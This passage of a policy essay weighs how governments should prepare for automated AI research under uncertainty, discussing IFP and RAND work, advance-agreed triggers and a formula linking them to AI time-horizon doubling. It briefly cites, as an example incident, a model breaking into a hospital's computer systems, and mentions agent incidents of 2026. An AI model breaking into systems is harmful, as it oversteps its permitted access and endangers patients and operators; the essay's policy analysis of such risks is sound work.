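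Fist and colleagues want measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, their full report, recommends at least $84 million a year for AISI's American counterpart, about eight times its present budget. Better testing fits their standard well, but another of their aims, extending America's lead over China, fits it less well. A longer lead could allow more time for safety work, but it could also make China race harder, and it would not address the risk from a dangerous model built in the United States.

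### Uncertainty as an excuse

People on both sides can use uncertainty to support what they already wanted. An opponent of AI can present every gap in the evidence as a reason for restrictions. *Iron Makes Iron* warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to treat any use of AI in AI research as a danger, although the practice is old, and to ignore the harm that restrictions would do to growth and national security. The author works for OpenAI and so has an interest in the matter, but the harm would be real.

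*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in the same newsletter, concedes more. It calls the uncertainty itself the most important fact for policymakers and says the public mostly has to rely on "faith in the frontier labs". It still opposes imposing safety standards at that point, because it doubts that policymakers could design them. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, which could be out of date before they take effect. It is a weaker objection to reporting requirements, because officials don't need to know how to make a model safe to ask for an account of an incident, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

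Experts have shared some of this doubt. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US-based specialists in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They were not optimistic about the feasibility or desirability of most, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. They answered before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

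Uncertainty is just as convenient for a government that would prefer not to legislate. Mondaq reports that Lord Tarassenko cited the Hugging Face attack when he sought amendments on legal powers for AISI. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience because the bill covers only 12 sectors and leaves out much of the economy. The government has so far rejected that proposal. It may be right that existing regulators know their industries better, but that only affects who should regulate and doesn't justify delay.

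AI keeps changing, so some of the evidence will always be missing. Ministers who say they are waiting for more evidence should therefore be able to say what would be enough for them to act.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A trigger is a signal that sets off a response agreed on beforehand. The town by the river could decide to evacuate the low streets when the water reaches a certain mark on the bridge. People who disagree about next year's rainfall can agree to this, and if the river stays low, nobody has to leave home. Developers' capability thresholds work in a similar way.

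Fist and colleagues suggest that governments define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed it, governments would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing research in this way would do more good than harm.

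The main weakness is that AI may reach a dangerous level before the response is ready. To allow for this, the trigger has to be lower:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants new rules in force before AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a month of work (167 hours). If AI's time horizon doubles every four months and the rules take a year, the government should start when the horizon reaches about 21 hours. If the rules take two years, it should start at 2.6 hours, which GPT-5 had passed by August 2025. Even if the doubling time is 196 days, a two-year response should start at about 13 hours, roughly the level that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. With either doubling time, a government that needs two years would have had to start by early 2026.

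The signal may also be hard to read. METR marks its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so nobody could use them to confirm that a model had reached 21 hours. For automated research, companies hold most of the evidence and often write the definitions. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That warning is useful, but it reached the public through a stock-market filing, and outsiders can't easily check how close the company is to meeting the definition. In RAND's model, verification becomes less effective as AGI appears closer, because there is less time left to punish a country that cheats.

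Governments can gain time by taking the slow legal steps before the signal arrives. The bill would let ministers update the cyber-security rules without a new Act of Parliament, and order organisations covered by the bill to act when national security requires it. This could shorten some responses from years to weeks, although Mondaq notes that it gives more power to ministers than to those who scrutinise them. The powers mainly concern essential services and their suppliers, so they could help a hospital prepare for dangerous AI agents, but a trigger for slowing the research that produces those agents would need separate powers.

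Governments can also respond in stages. An early, unreliable signal might lead only to more frequent testing and compulsory reports, which would do little harm if the signal proved false. Restrictions on research would need stronger evidence, some of which would come from the earlier tests and reports.
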